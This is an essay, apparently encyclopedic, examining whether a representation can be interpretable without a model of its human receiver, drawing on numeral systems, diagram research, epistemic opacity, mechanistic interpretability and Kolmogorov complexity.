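# Whether a representation can be interpretable without a model of the human who receives it

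## What the question asks

Interpretability is the degree to which someone can understand a thing that represents or computes something else. The term is used mostly in machine learning, where programs learn from examples how to make predictions. Many of these programs are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very large number of simple numerical steps, and their engineers often cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers therefore draw pictures of what parts of a network respond to, attach written explanations to its outputs, or build simpler models from the start. They call the results interpretable, a description that mentions no reader. But a loan applicant may not understand a picture that a specialist reads at a glance. People disagree about whether "interpretable" describes the picture alone or the picture together with its reader,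 and about whether making such pictures requires a theory of the reader.

A representation is anything that stands for something else and that someone can use to learn about that thing. Examples include a numeral, a diagram, a pattern of activity in a neural network, and an explanation. The receiver is the person or system that has to make sense of the representation. A model of the receiver is an explicit description, in words, mathematics or software, of what the receiver knows, perceives and can compute.

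### Eleven, written three ways

The number eleven is 11 in everyday decimal notation, XI in Roman numerals and 1011 in binary. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, set the three side by side in a table of number systems. All three name one number, and anyone who knows the rules can turn each into the others and back without loss. The decimal form is one ten and one unit. The Roman form is a sign for ten and a sign for one. The binary form is a sum of powers of two:

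1011 = 1×8 + 0×4 + 1×2 + 1×1 = 11

In this sense the three carry the same information, but they differ in how much work it takes to extract a particular fact. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. Decimal notation makes a number's breakdown into powers of ten explicit, so a reader sees at once whether a number is a power of ten but has trouble seeing whether it is a power of two. Binary does the reverse. Halving 1011 in binary only requires removing the last digit, which is the remainder, and leaves 101, or five. Dividing by ten is just as easy in decimal but laborious in binary. With Roman numerals, a reader can add XI and VI without an addition table by combining the signs and sorting them into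 XVII. The best notation depends on the operation someone wants to perform, a general point well known to computer scientists that *Numbers as Data Structures* (2011) applies to numerals.

Whether Roman numerals are harder to use than Arabic ones is disputed. Marr held that multiplication with Roman numerals is not at all easy, and that this was a key reason why Roman culture did not develop mathematics as the Arabic cultures did. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, wrote out algorithms for adding and multiplying in both systems, compared the elementary steps, and concluded that the two are computationally similar, though they acknowledge that many people dispute this. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, showed 204 adults sequences of invented number signs in order, without explaining the rules. Half saw a system in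 which a sign keeps its value wherever it stands, as in Roman numerals, and half saw one in which position changes the value, as in decimal. Both groups worked out the structure well enough to compare numbers they had never seen, and the Roman-like system had a small advantage. The task involved only comparing and ordering, so the result doesn't test Marr's claim about multiplication. But it is a reason not to judge a notation's difficulty by looking at it, particularly for anyone who has used decimal since childhood.

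The three numerals also suit different receivers. Electronic circuits work best with binary, while people supply their data in base ten and want the results in base ten. Marr wrote that an engineer can either convert in both directions or accept less efficient circuits that calculate directly in decimal. Most general-purpose computers of his day converted, while most pocket calculators worked in decimal. Roman numerals survive on clock faces and in the names of kings, where they aren't needed for calculation. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that language models, programs that learn from large collections of text, do the same arithmetic better when the numerals appear in scripts and formats common in their data.

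Even to say that two representations carry "the same information" is to assume something about the receiver. The marks 11 mean eleven to someone reading decimal and three to someone reading binary, and nothing in the marks themselves determines which is meant. Marr's definition covers this by counting the rule for reading the marks as part of the representation, but then it matters whether the receiver has the rule. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, concluded that a number system is spread across the mind and the external environment. Someone who multiplies 12 by 34 on paper relies on both the written digits and a memorized multiplication table.

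### Three questions that look like one

The numerals make it easy to say that interpretability is "relative to the reader" and stop there. That phrase runs together three questions with possibly different answers:

- Dependence: does the interpretability of a representation depend on who receives it?
- Definition: can anyone define interpretability without naming a receiver?
- Modelling: can anyone produce or measure an interpretable representation without an explicit model of its receiver?

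Even if interpretability depends on the receiver, a definition of it might not need to mention one. For example, the number of signs in a numeral can be counted without reference to a reader. Eleven takes two signs as 11, two as XI and four as 1011. The count could still be a fair guide to how easily people copy the numerals, just as type size in points is a fair guide to legibility although the definition of a point does not mention the eye. This works as long as the receivers are similar enough in the relevant respect. When they are not, the count fails as a guide, and nothing in the count reveals the failure. A circuit, for instance, has no trouble with 1011 despite its four signs.

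Even if interpretability depends on the person who receives a representation, it may not require a model of that person. Suppose a toolmaker carves a sickle handle for a harvester, shaves the wood where it raises a blister, and repeats this until the handle fits. The fit depends on the harvester's hand, since the same handle would be wrong for a child. But the toolmaker has no theory of hands and could not say how long the harvester's fingers are. The toolmaker needs only a hand to try the handle on and a complaint when it hurts. A writer who revises a leaflet until test readers stop misunderstanding it works in the same way.

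The definition above requires a model to be an explicit description. In a loose sense, the finished handle is itself a model of the hand, since someone could work out a good deal about the hand from its curves. But if every object that fits something counted as a model of it, nobody could make a fitting object without a model, and the modelling question would have a trivial answer.

The example also suggests when an explicit model of the receiver might be useful. Through trial, the toolmaker can find a handle that fits the people who tried it, but has no grounds for predicting whether it will fit a left-handed stranger. Measurements of hands and an account of grip might provide those grounds. So whether a model is needed is partly a practical question, which depends on which receivers are available for trial, how many trials are feasible, and how much the next receiver will differ from the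 last.

### How the question arose, and the positions people take

Machine learning researchers first built techniques to improve interpretability, and their definitions of it, where they gave any, varied from one technique to the next. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues trace the early attempts to organize this work. In 2014, Freitas examined five kinds of classification model and discussed how to measure their interpretability. In 2016, Lipton sorted the methods into a taxonomy. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something they care about, and Kirsch pointed out that one should consider interpretability with reference to a specific user or group. The same year, Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed measuring interpretability by how well a particular target, human or machine,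 performs a particular task.

Tomsett and colleagues then argued that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable. They separated six roles, covering those who create a system, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, supplied the data, or audit the system. One person may hold several. Eight years later, most researchers still do not seem to specify whom their work is for, since *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) asks them to be explicit about their intended audience and the decisions they hope to support.

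Four positions have come out of this, and many writers sit between two of them.

The property view holds that a representation's own structure determines whether it is interpretable, regardless of who receives it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) comes close to this view. It treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, so that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. But the paper does not fully adopt the view, because it also refers to a user's ability to compute or approximate the model, and it calls interpretability a modelling choice, not an inherent property.

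On the relational view, a representation is interpretable only to some receiver, for some purpose. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), Zhou and Danks hold that interpretability has to be measured against the receiver's goals, which differ between engineers, users and the people a decision affects. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the view, in which any function can in principle be interpretable, but always relative to a given user.

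An intermediate view makes interpretability relative to humans in general. Gilpin and colleagues, whose definition Beisbart and Räz (2022) discuss in *Philosophy of science at sea*, want a description of a system's internals that is "understandable to humans". This definition includes the receiver only as a human being, so it ignores differences between people, such as a physicist and a loan applicant.

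Finally, some writers doubt that "interpretability" names a single quality. Lipton argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. Krishnan went further and argued that we can state the goals interpretability serves, such as finding bias or justifying a model, without using the word, and that we should pursue those goals directly.

These positions answer the dependence question, or in Lipton's and Krishnan's case challenge it, but none of them alone answers the modelling question. Someone who holds the relational view may still expect trial and error to be enough, and someone who holds the intermediate view may want a detailed psychology of the average reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) shows one way to join the two questions. It includes a user with limited computing power in its conditions for interpretability, one of which is that each shared concept has the same meaning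 for the model and the user.

### Understanding, faithfulness and access

Two other qualities are easy to confuse with interpretability. One is faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model does, whether or not anyone understands it. Suppose a bank's model rejects people largely because of their postcode, but the bank tells a rejected applicant that her income was too low. She understands the explanation, but it is false. If the bank instead sent her every numerical weight in the model, the information would be correct but useless to her. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations come about, separates the two qualities for this reason. Its definitions of interpretability describe what an observer can understand and do not guarantee faithfulness.

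Faithfulness depends on how an explanation compares with a model, not on the reader, so we can check it without knowing anything about the applicant. For the same reason, no test of her comprehension will reveal that the letter about her income is unfaithful. Her own sense of having understood is even weaker evidence, since hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence that feeling, as Beisbart and Räz note, citing work by Trout.

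In practice the two qualities conflict. Rudin, a computer scientist who favours simple models over explanations of complicated ones, argues that every explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely correct one would just duplicate the model. Beisbart and Räz suggest that we require explanations to be true, but accept that people can gain some understanding from a simplified model if they know where it goes wrong. They admit that this is controversial, since some philosophers think that understanding is little more than knowing a correct explanation. Their suggestion also depends on what the receiver knows, because a simplified model can mislead someone who is unaware of its limits.

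The other quality is access, and here Zhong distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand. An analyst at the bank examines the data, the model and its output, and selects some findings to pass on to the applicant, who reads them with her own background and purpose. Making the information visible doesn't guarantee that she understands it, so the bank has to observe whether she does. Tomsett and colleagues draw a similar line between transparency, which is how much information a system provides about its workings and training data, and interpretability, which is how well someone can gain and use that information. They add that the bank may not want the applicant to understand too well, since she could then game the score.

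The analyst is also a receiver, and access does not guarantee understanding for her either. An engineer can print every parameter of a network she trained. But Beisbart and Räz observe that scientists who know all the parameters still do not understand the network's dynamics, because it has too many interacting parts for them to easily match its activity to features they recognise in the data.

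## Philosophical arguments on each side

The best-developed argument for the relational view starts from the difference between having information and being able to use it. An engineer who prints out her network's parameters has all the information about what it computes, but she still can't do much with it. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, asked why people solving problems in physics and geometry use a diagram when the text already contains everything they need.

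### The same information, different work

Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that comes quickly and easily from one also comes quickly and easily from the other. Decimal and binary numerals are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

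Their simplest worked example is a pulley puzzle. A weight of 1 hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of the rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C, and ends at the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. The problem is to find the second weight, given that everything balances. The first rope pulls down with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so the second rope has a tension of 1 + 1 = 2. The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, which gives a force of 2 + 2 = 4. The first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 4 + 1 = 5.

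Larkin and Simon translated the text of the puzzle into a list of formal statements and wrote the relevant physics as four rules. They then counted how many items a program would have to look at if it searched the list in order before applying each rule. The seven steps of the solution took 138 looks. The last step alone took 31, partly because the program had to check that no other rope held the second weight. Next they filed the same facts by location, as a drawing does. This removed nearly all the searching, because a program attending to one spot had all the facts about that spot available and moved only to adjoining spots.

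The argument for the relational view then runs as follows:

1. Two representations can carry the same information and differ in how much work it takes to draw a given conclusion from them.
2. How much work it takes depends on what the receiver can search, recognise and infer.
3. Receivers differ in these abilities.
4. A representation is interpretable to the extent that its receiver can draw the conclusions she needs without too much work.
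5. So whether a representation is interpretable depends on its receiver.

Larkin and Simon give several examples of how receivers differ. A chess expert sees an open file (a line of empty squares running towards the opponent) where a beginner sees only individual empty squares. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones has great trouble reading Russian in Roman letters. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but diagrams are largely useless to a student who has never learned to make inferences from them.

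Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, objects that Larkin and Simon's program modelled only one use of the diagram, moving from a part to the parts connected to it, and not the diagram itself. A table could serve the same purpose, and people also use the drawing in other ways, such as spotting a symmetry. In a second example, from geometry, the program finds the angles and triangles by a long search, which Larkin and Simon then leave out of the count because they assume the human eye does it with almost no effort. So the contrast between 138 looks and almost none compares two ways of working, and does not establish that diagrams are better than sentences in themselves. This objection is compatible with the relational view, since Waszek concludes that a novice and an expert who use the same diagram are, in Simon's sense of the word, using different representations.

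Counting the reader's abilities as part of the representation does little to defend the property view. Larkin and Simon do define a representation as a data structure together with the programs that work on it, but they place those programs in the problem solver's memory. The representation would then include part of the reader, and interpretability would no longer be a property it has independently of the reader. A better defence is that if a diagram lets nearly every sighted person draw the same inferences with almost no effort, as Larkin and Simon assume, its interpretability depends on little more than the receiver being a sighted human. The strength of this defence depends on how much of seeing is learned through training. The difficulty shows in Larkin and Simon's own program, which omits one pattern, alternate interior angles, because they were not sure that it was obvious to everyone.

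The figure of 138 came from an explicit model of a receiver who searches a list in order. A reader who first made an index would need fewer looks. But Larkin and Simon could instead have given the text to some students and the drawing to others and timed them, without any theory of how students search. Their argument supports the view that interpretability depends on the receiver, but it does not settle whether anyone has to model the receiver.

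### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers of science have had a parallel debate about computer simulations, which scientists rely on without being able to follow every step. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, proposed what Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes as the earliest and most frequently cited definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes knowing them all impossible. If E(P) stands for the relevant elements of a process P, then:

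P is opaque to X at t ⇔ at least one element of E(P) is unknown to X at t

One argument for the relational view is that interpretability can change over time. A climate scientist who cannot follow a colleague's program may be able to after a month with the documentation, even though nobody has changed the program. If a quality can change while the thing itself stays the same, it does not belong to the thing alone.

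Greif points out that opacity varies with the agent at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want to find out, and kinds of agents differ in the amount and complexity of information they can process. Humphreys considered a future science that artificial systems could follow but people could not.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too unclear to support this argument, because Humphreys does not explain which elements are relevant or what it takes to know one. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, the scientist knows something about each, such as its result, so the simulation is not opaque. There are too many steps to know if it is divided into single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. The agent's interests cannot determine which elements are relevant either, because then a process would stop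 being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

Durán and Formanek proposed a revised condition for opacity in 2018, which Beisbart summarises as nobody being able to check by hand whether the process is correct. This is much clearer, but it barely refers to the individual agent, since no human can check a climate simulation by hand, whoever tries. For very large computations, then, opacity is relative to humans as a kind, which supports the intermediate view more than the relational one. Being able to check each step is also less than understanding. Under Beisbart's own definition, a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

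Greif raises the possibility that some opacity is inherent in computing, whoever the observer is. The builder of a physical model chooses each part because it resembles some part of the thing modelled. A digital computer models the weather, a chess game or a loan decision with the same small set of operations, none of which resembles any part of what is modelled. If understanding a model means grasping how its parts correspond to the world, nobody can understand a computer model from its elementary operations. This opacity seems to be a fact about the machine, but Greif's solution is to interpret the computer's output through visualisations or other forms suitable to human agents, and which forms are suitable depends on the agents.

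### Answers to the questions people ask

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic (the fact to explain), a set of alternatives to that fact, and a standard for what kind of reason is relevant. The alternatives and the standard often depend on context because the wording leaves them open. When the loan applicant asks why the bank rejected her, she may mean why it rejected her but accepted her brother, or why it rejected her instead of offering a smaller loan. These questions need different answers. She may also want reasons she can act on, while an auditor wants reasons that bear on whether the bank broke the law.

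*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) argues that an interpretable representation in machine learning has to explain something to someone, that explaining is answering a question, and that the question comes from the person who asks it. A developer and a regulator can study the same feature-attribution plot, a chart of how much each input contributed to an output, and disagree over whether it explains anything. The usual measures of such a plot, including its faithfulness to the model, do not cover how it relates to the viewer's question.

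Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's account puts no limit on which kinds of reasons may count as relevant, so an astrologer could explain the date of a man's death by the position of the planets at his birth. Some limits have to come from how the world works. A more serious difficulty for the present question is that the account ignores whether the person asking can follow the answer. Once a question is fully stated, with its alternatives and its standard of relevance, the correct answer is the same for everyone who asks it, including the developer and the regulator. The account therefore supports the claim that interpretability is relative to a purpose, but adds little to the claim that interpretability is relative to what a receiver knows and can do.

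*Explanation for Whom?* makes a practical proposal that fits this reading. It proposes one record of a decision rather than a separate explanation for each audience. The record gives each legitimate question its own marked answer and shows any divergence between the answers. Whoever makes the record needs a list of questions and a view about which are legitimate, but not a psychological model of the people who ask them.

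Zhou and Danks argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (2020) that there are several kinds of intelligibility, each tied to a group and its goals. People want a system to be intelligible so that they can do something with it. An engineer wants to repair it, while a rejected applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again. A description that serves one may not serve the other. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* summarises their view as holding that a model is never interpretable in itself, only prospectively, to a particular audience.

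One can object that this confuses being useless with being unreadable. Someone lost in Turin can read a street map of Lyon, though it does not help him. The applicant might likewise understand the engineer's fault report and have no use for it. If she cannot understand it, the reason is that she lacks the engineer's knowledge, and her case then supports the argument from differing abilities. Zhou and Danks could answer that people always read for some purpose. A visitor who can find a street on the map but cannot estimate a distance has read it well for one purpose and badly for another. That seems right, so a claim of interpretability should state a task. But it does not follow that two people with the same training and different jobs will differ in what they can read.

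### Explanations that exist before anyone reads them

Some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, hold an ontic account of explanation, in which an explanation is a structure in the world. A cracked valve explains an engine's failure whether or not a mechanic opens the engine, and the mechanic's report only describes that explanation. In the rival epistemic account, an explanation is whatever makes the failure understandable or predictable to someone, possibly by simplifying.

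Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the ontic account to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, the computation by which a network arrives at its outputs. They justify it with an argument that no receiver enters:

1. A network that performs well on inputs it has never met has picked up regularities in its training data.
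2. It exploits them through an internal structure that causes its outputs.
3. The structure that causes an output explains it.
4. So the network contains an explanation of its own behaviour before anyone looks inside.

They call this internal explanation the "ur-explanation", and researchers can be right or wrong about it. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M, over a set of inputs, to the extent that the values E gives for each layer closely match M's actual values. Matching the final output is not enough. Two programs may both sort a list correctly, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by merging sorted halves, but a description of how the first works would be false of the second.

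This definition does not refer to a receiver and does not need to, but it does not define interpretability. Suppose E is the network itself, with every parameter printed out. All its layers match perfectly, yet it is the document that the engineer could not use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim otherwise. They want explanations that compress what they explain, but they observe that a zip file also compresses without obviously helping anyone to understand, so they count only compressions that facilitate understanding as explanations. They call the best explanation "interpreter-relative" because it depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with and on what she wants to do. A crude adjustment to a model, for example, needs less precision than a guarantee about its safety. Their ontic argument establishes that there is something to interpret, but they largely side with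 the relational view on whether anyone can interpret it.

The existence of an explanation doesn't show that it is interpretable, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a further premise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Some of the concepts a machine uses are ones humans don't yet understand but could acquire with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Others, which they call alien concepts, may be beyond any translation. The strong form of the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures without arguing for either, and say that a convincing refutation of the weak form should make researchers in the field consider changing direction.

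They suggest how a proof might go, following the physicist David Deutsch. One universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps one mind of a sufficient kind can likewise understand any other. But a person with enough paper and time could carry out all of a network's multiplications by hand and arrive at its output without understanding the network any better. The analogy also leaves out time, which is the difference between informational and computational equivalence. The strong form allows people as much time as they need, as well as memory devices and other aids. A concept that takes three generations of specialists to grasp would therefore count as understandable, even though an explanation built on it would be no use to an applicant with a week to appeal.

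If separately trained learners reach the same concepts, the weak form becomes more plausible. But even the strong form, if true, would not show that the property view is correct. If every book in a library is in Danish, a Dane can read any of them, but only because she knows Danish.

### Unseen patterns and Newton's law

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) contains another argument that might seem to favour the property view. Dennett argued that a pattern is really present in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone can find that description. One of his examples is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars, and then some fraction of the dots changes colour at random.

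A complete list of the dots takes one binary digit, or bit, per dot, or 900 bits in total. If 1 percent of the dots have changed, a shorter description gives the rule for the bars and lists the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to state the position of any dot, so the exceptions take 9 × 10 = 90 bits, plus a few for the rule. This is far fewer than 900, so the pattern is real. If 10 percent have changed, a plain list of exceptions takes 90 × 10 = 900 bits, which is no shorter than the complete list, although a more efficient code would need fewer than 500. If half the dots have changed at random, no description based on the bars is shorter than the complete list, and the pattern is gone. None of these results depends on whether anyone is looking at the dots.

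Patterns in a representation do not make it interpretable independently of a reader, because a real pattern can be unreadable. A pseudo-random number generator, for example, is a short program that turns a starting number into a long sequence of digits with no visible order. Anyone with the program and the starting number can reproduce the sequence, so by Dennett's test it contains a very strong pattern. Someone who has only the digits will not find that pattern. Dennett allowed that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that are invisible to us. His argument is about whether patterns exist, so someone who holds the relational view can accept all of it.

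Gambhir and colleagues use the same kind of generator to illustrate their own point, that one can predict what a large neural network will do in principle but not in practice. The example is awkward for their suggestion that interpretability is analogous to a model's description length, because a generator's program may be only a few lines long.

Their main argument for locating interpretability in a model's form is the example of Newton's law of gravity. It shows that the value of the gravitational constant hardly matters. To show that the reader doesn't matter either, they would have had to keep the law the same and change the reader, which they do not do. They write that one can predict closed orbits from the structure of the law alone, without any data. A physicist can do this, but a reader who knows what each symbol stands for and has never studied calculus could work out only the force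 between two planets, not the elliptical orbit that follows from it.

Gambhir and colleagues concede much of this. They call their definition subjective, because the designer or user of a model decides what she can interpret, and they warn against treating their ranking of models as definitive. On the most charitable reading, they claim that among people with similar training, differences in form account for most of the differences in interpretability. That may well be true, and it may be all that physicists writing for other physicists need.

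### Interpretability as a disposition

A sugar cube on a shelf is soluble although nobody has put it in water. Its solubility belongs to the sugar and results from its molecular structure, and yet nobody can explain what solubility is without mentioning a liquid. Philosophers call such a quality a disposition. Perhaps interpretability is one too:

R is interpretable ⇔ if a standard receiver studied R under standard conditions, that receiver would come to understand what R represents

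Beisbart takes this view of the opposite quality, describing a method's opacity as its disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. One advantage of the proposal is that a diagram can be interpretable before anyone has read it. The proposal also explains why engineers can call a picture interpretable without naming a reader, just as a cook can call sugar soluble without mentioning water. On this view, any definition of interpretability must still name a receiver, but once people agree on a standard receiver, a representation's interpretability no longer depends on who is reading it.

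The answer then depends on who the standard receiver is. Chemists can specify a standard solvent easily, because samples of pure water are alike, and they state the solvent and temperature when they need precision. Beisbart suggests a human being, or a scientist, with average abilities. He admits that it is unclear what average abilities are, but replies that this does not matter in practice because simulations turn out to be opaque wherever one sets the standard. He is probably right about simulations, but his reply fails for anything that some people can read and others cannot. Suppose a bank tests a chart with twenty questions, and half of its customers answer nineteen correctly while the other half answer seven. The average score is thirteen, which no customer received and which does not help the bank decide whom to send the chart to.

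Another candidate for the receiver is a competent reader, someone who has learned the notation. A chess diagram is interpretable to such a reader, who can also see which files are open. But a great many things become readable with enough training, and this standard doesn't show how much training each one takes. Taken to its limit, it would make everything interpretable to some receiver, and "interpretable" would no longer distinguish one representation from another.

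European consumer law addresses a similar problem. It judges whether an advertisement misleads people by how it would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, this test is not statistical, and courts must use their own judgement. The average consumer is therefore a norm for what a business may fairly expect its customers to know and notice. Such a norm would help in judging whether the bank's letter was good enough, but not in finding out how many applicants understood it.

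The directive also provides that when a business aims a practice at a particular group, courts should consider the average member of that group. A defender of the dispositional account can likewise treat interpretability to engineers and interpretability to loan applicants as two dispositions of the same chart. This is sensible, but defenders of the relational view recommend the same thing, and the two views then differ only in wording.

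Reading changes the reader, so a second diagram of the same type is easier to read than the first. A full description of the standard receiver would therefore have to include how much practice she has had, which is why Humphreys's definition mentions a time.

Fixing a standard receiver does not seem to require an explicit model of that receiver, because one can fix a standard by pointing to an example. For many years the metre was defined as the length of a particular metal bar kept near Paris, and a bank could similarly choose fifty of its customers as its standard receiver. However, the bar's keepers knew that metal expands when heated, so they had to specify its temperature. Whoever chooses the fifty customers likewise needs some idea of which differences between people affect how they read a chart, though this is less than a model of the receiver.

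### One quality or several

All these arguments assume that "interpretable" names a single quality. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), denies that anyone has shown this. She argues that nobody has defined the word precisely for algorithms, so there is no way to check whether a technical feature, such as a small number of parameters, captures its meaning. She also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often reach in other ways. For example, a bank can test whether its model discriminates against women by comparing the model's decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. This doesn't require understanding the model, although it can miss discrimination that works through other details of the applications. In Krishnan's view, calls for interpretability present one possible solution as if it were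 the problem.

If she is right, the dependence question has to be answered separately for each of the things people want. The time someone needs to work out a small model's output by hand may vary little among people who can do arithmetic, but whether someone can tell from an explanation what to change in her next credit application will depend heavily on what she knows about credit. Gambhir and colleagues lean towards the property view, but a distinction they make also supports this conclusion. They separate interpretability, which concerns a model's form, from explainability, which is the ability to connect the model with existing knowledge of its subject. Explainability is relational by this definition, and they hold that it does not exist without such knowledge to compare the model to.

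Krishnan's critics can answer that some people want understanding for its own sake. A physicist may want to know why a model makes a certain prediction, and she can't learn that by testing its outputs. A bank also can't learn much from comparing paired applications about how its model will behave in a recession that nobody has tested it on. Vagueness alone is not a strong reason to give up a word, either. Doctors use the idea of health every day, though they cannot define it precisely. But they do so by measuring blood pressure and lung capacity, which is close to what Krishnan recommends.

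So her case works better as advice about method than as a proof that there is nothing to argue about. But anyone who follows the advice still has to consider the receiver, because someone who replaces "interpretable" with "justified" soon has to decide whether the justification is for a court or for the applicant.

### The regress

Another objection is that, even if interpretability depends on the receiver, requiring an explicit model of the receiver leads to an infinite regress. Such a model is itself a representation, and the designer has to understand it. By the same requirement, whoever made it interpretable to her needed a model of her, which they also had to understand, and so on. The series could never have started, so nobody could have made anything interpretable, yet people drew usable maps long before anyone wrote a description of a map reader.

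Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that it follows. When he does, the tortoise asks for another premise. The usual lesson is that at some point one has to make an inference instead of adding statements about inferences. Larkin and Simon illustrate the difference with two programs. One contains the statement that xy implies yx, which it has to find and then apply using a further rule. The other contains a rule that produces yx as soon as the program encounters xy. People's reading habits are like that rule. A reader does not consult a description of herself to read, and a designer who shares her habits can often write for her without consulting one either.

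The regress therefore refutes the claim that every interpretable representation requires an explicit model of its receiver. It does not refute the relational view, which does not include that claim, or the weaker claim that such a model sometimes helps.

A defender of modelling can also point out that software can use a model that nobody reads. For example, a program could store a list of the words a group of readers knows and replace any word in a leaflet that is not on the list. This may improve the leaflet even if nobody looks at the list. But if people still misunderstand the leaflet, someone has to be able to read the list to find out whether it was wrong. A word list is easier to read than a neural network trained to predict what readers will misunderstand. An engineer who relied on such a network to explain another network would be unable to explain either of them.

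## Formal measures that do not mention a receiver

If an engineer could calculate how interpretable a representation is from the representation alone, she would not need to test it on people or model them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several quantities that might make this possible, and most of the formulas have no term for the receiver. But anyone who applies one must first choose, for example, a programming language or a list of factors, and a choice that suits one receiver may not suit another.

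### The length of the shortest description

Gambhir and colleagues compared interpretability to a model's description length. Kolmogorov complexity is the exact version of that idea, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin worked out independently in the 1960s. Choose a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program. The complexity of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

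K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A short program can print "ab" sixteen times, but a program that prints thirty-two random characters almost certainly can't be much shorter than the characters themselves. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program, K_U, for every string, so researchers usually compress the string with ordinary software and treat the compressed size as an upper limit on K_U.

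The formula contains no reader, but it does contain a machine, and a different machine gives different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines there is a constant C such that, for every string x:

|K_U1(x) − K_U2(x)| ≤ C

The constant C depends on the two machines but not on x. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof. They number all possible programming languages and build a machine that reads e zeros followed by a one as an instruction to run the rest of the program in language number e. Any program in that language then needs e + 1 extra bits to run on the new machine, however long its output is. In practice the extra part is an interpreter, such as a Python program that runs LISP programs.

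Kolmogorov expected in 1965 that complexities measured on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, which is negligible for a text like *War and Peace*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) also treats the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings, even though it may be large. So for long objects, complexity is very nearly a property of the object itself, which is probably the best mathematical support for the property view.

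Explanations for people are usually short. The label "ripe fruit" has ten characters, or 80 bits at eight bits each, so a constant of 300 bits would be almost four times its length. The constant can also change which of two explanations counts as simpler. Suppose C is 300 bits, and explanation A takes 200 bits on one machine while explanation B takes 500. On another machine, A might take 450 bits and B only 250. The theorem guarantees the same ranking on both machines only if the two lengths differ by more than 2C, or 600 bits. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes that C can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes values for short strings unstable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that many people still see the choice of machine as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which builds on these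 ideas.

The constant corresponds roughly to the effort of learning a language. Someone who learns Russian to read *War and Peace* can spread that effort over the rest of Russian literature, but learning it to read one road sign would not be worth the effort. The theorem has no term for which languages a given reader already knows.

One response is to allow only "natural" machines. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. This excludes a machine built to print one complicated string on a single instruction. But somebody still has to choose the reference machine, and a machine that seems natural to a programmer may be very unlike a person.

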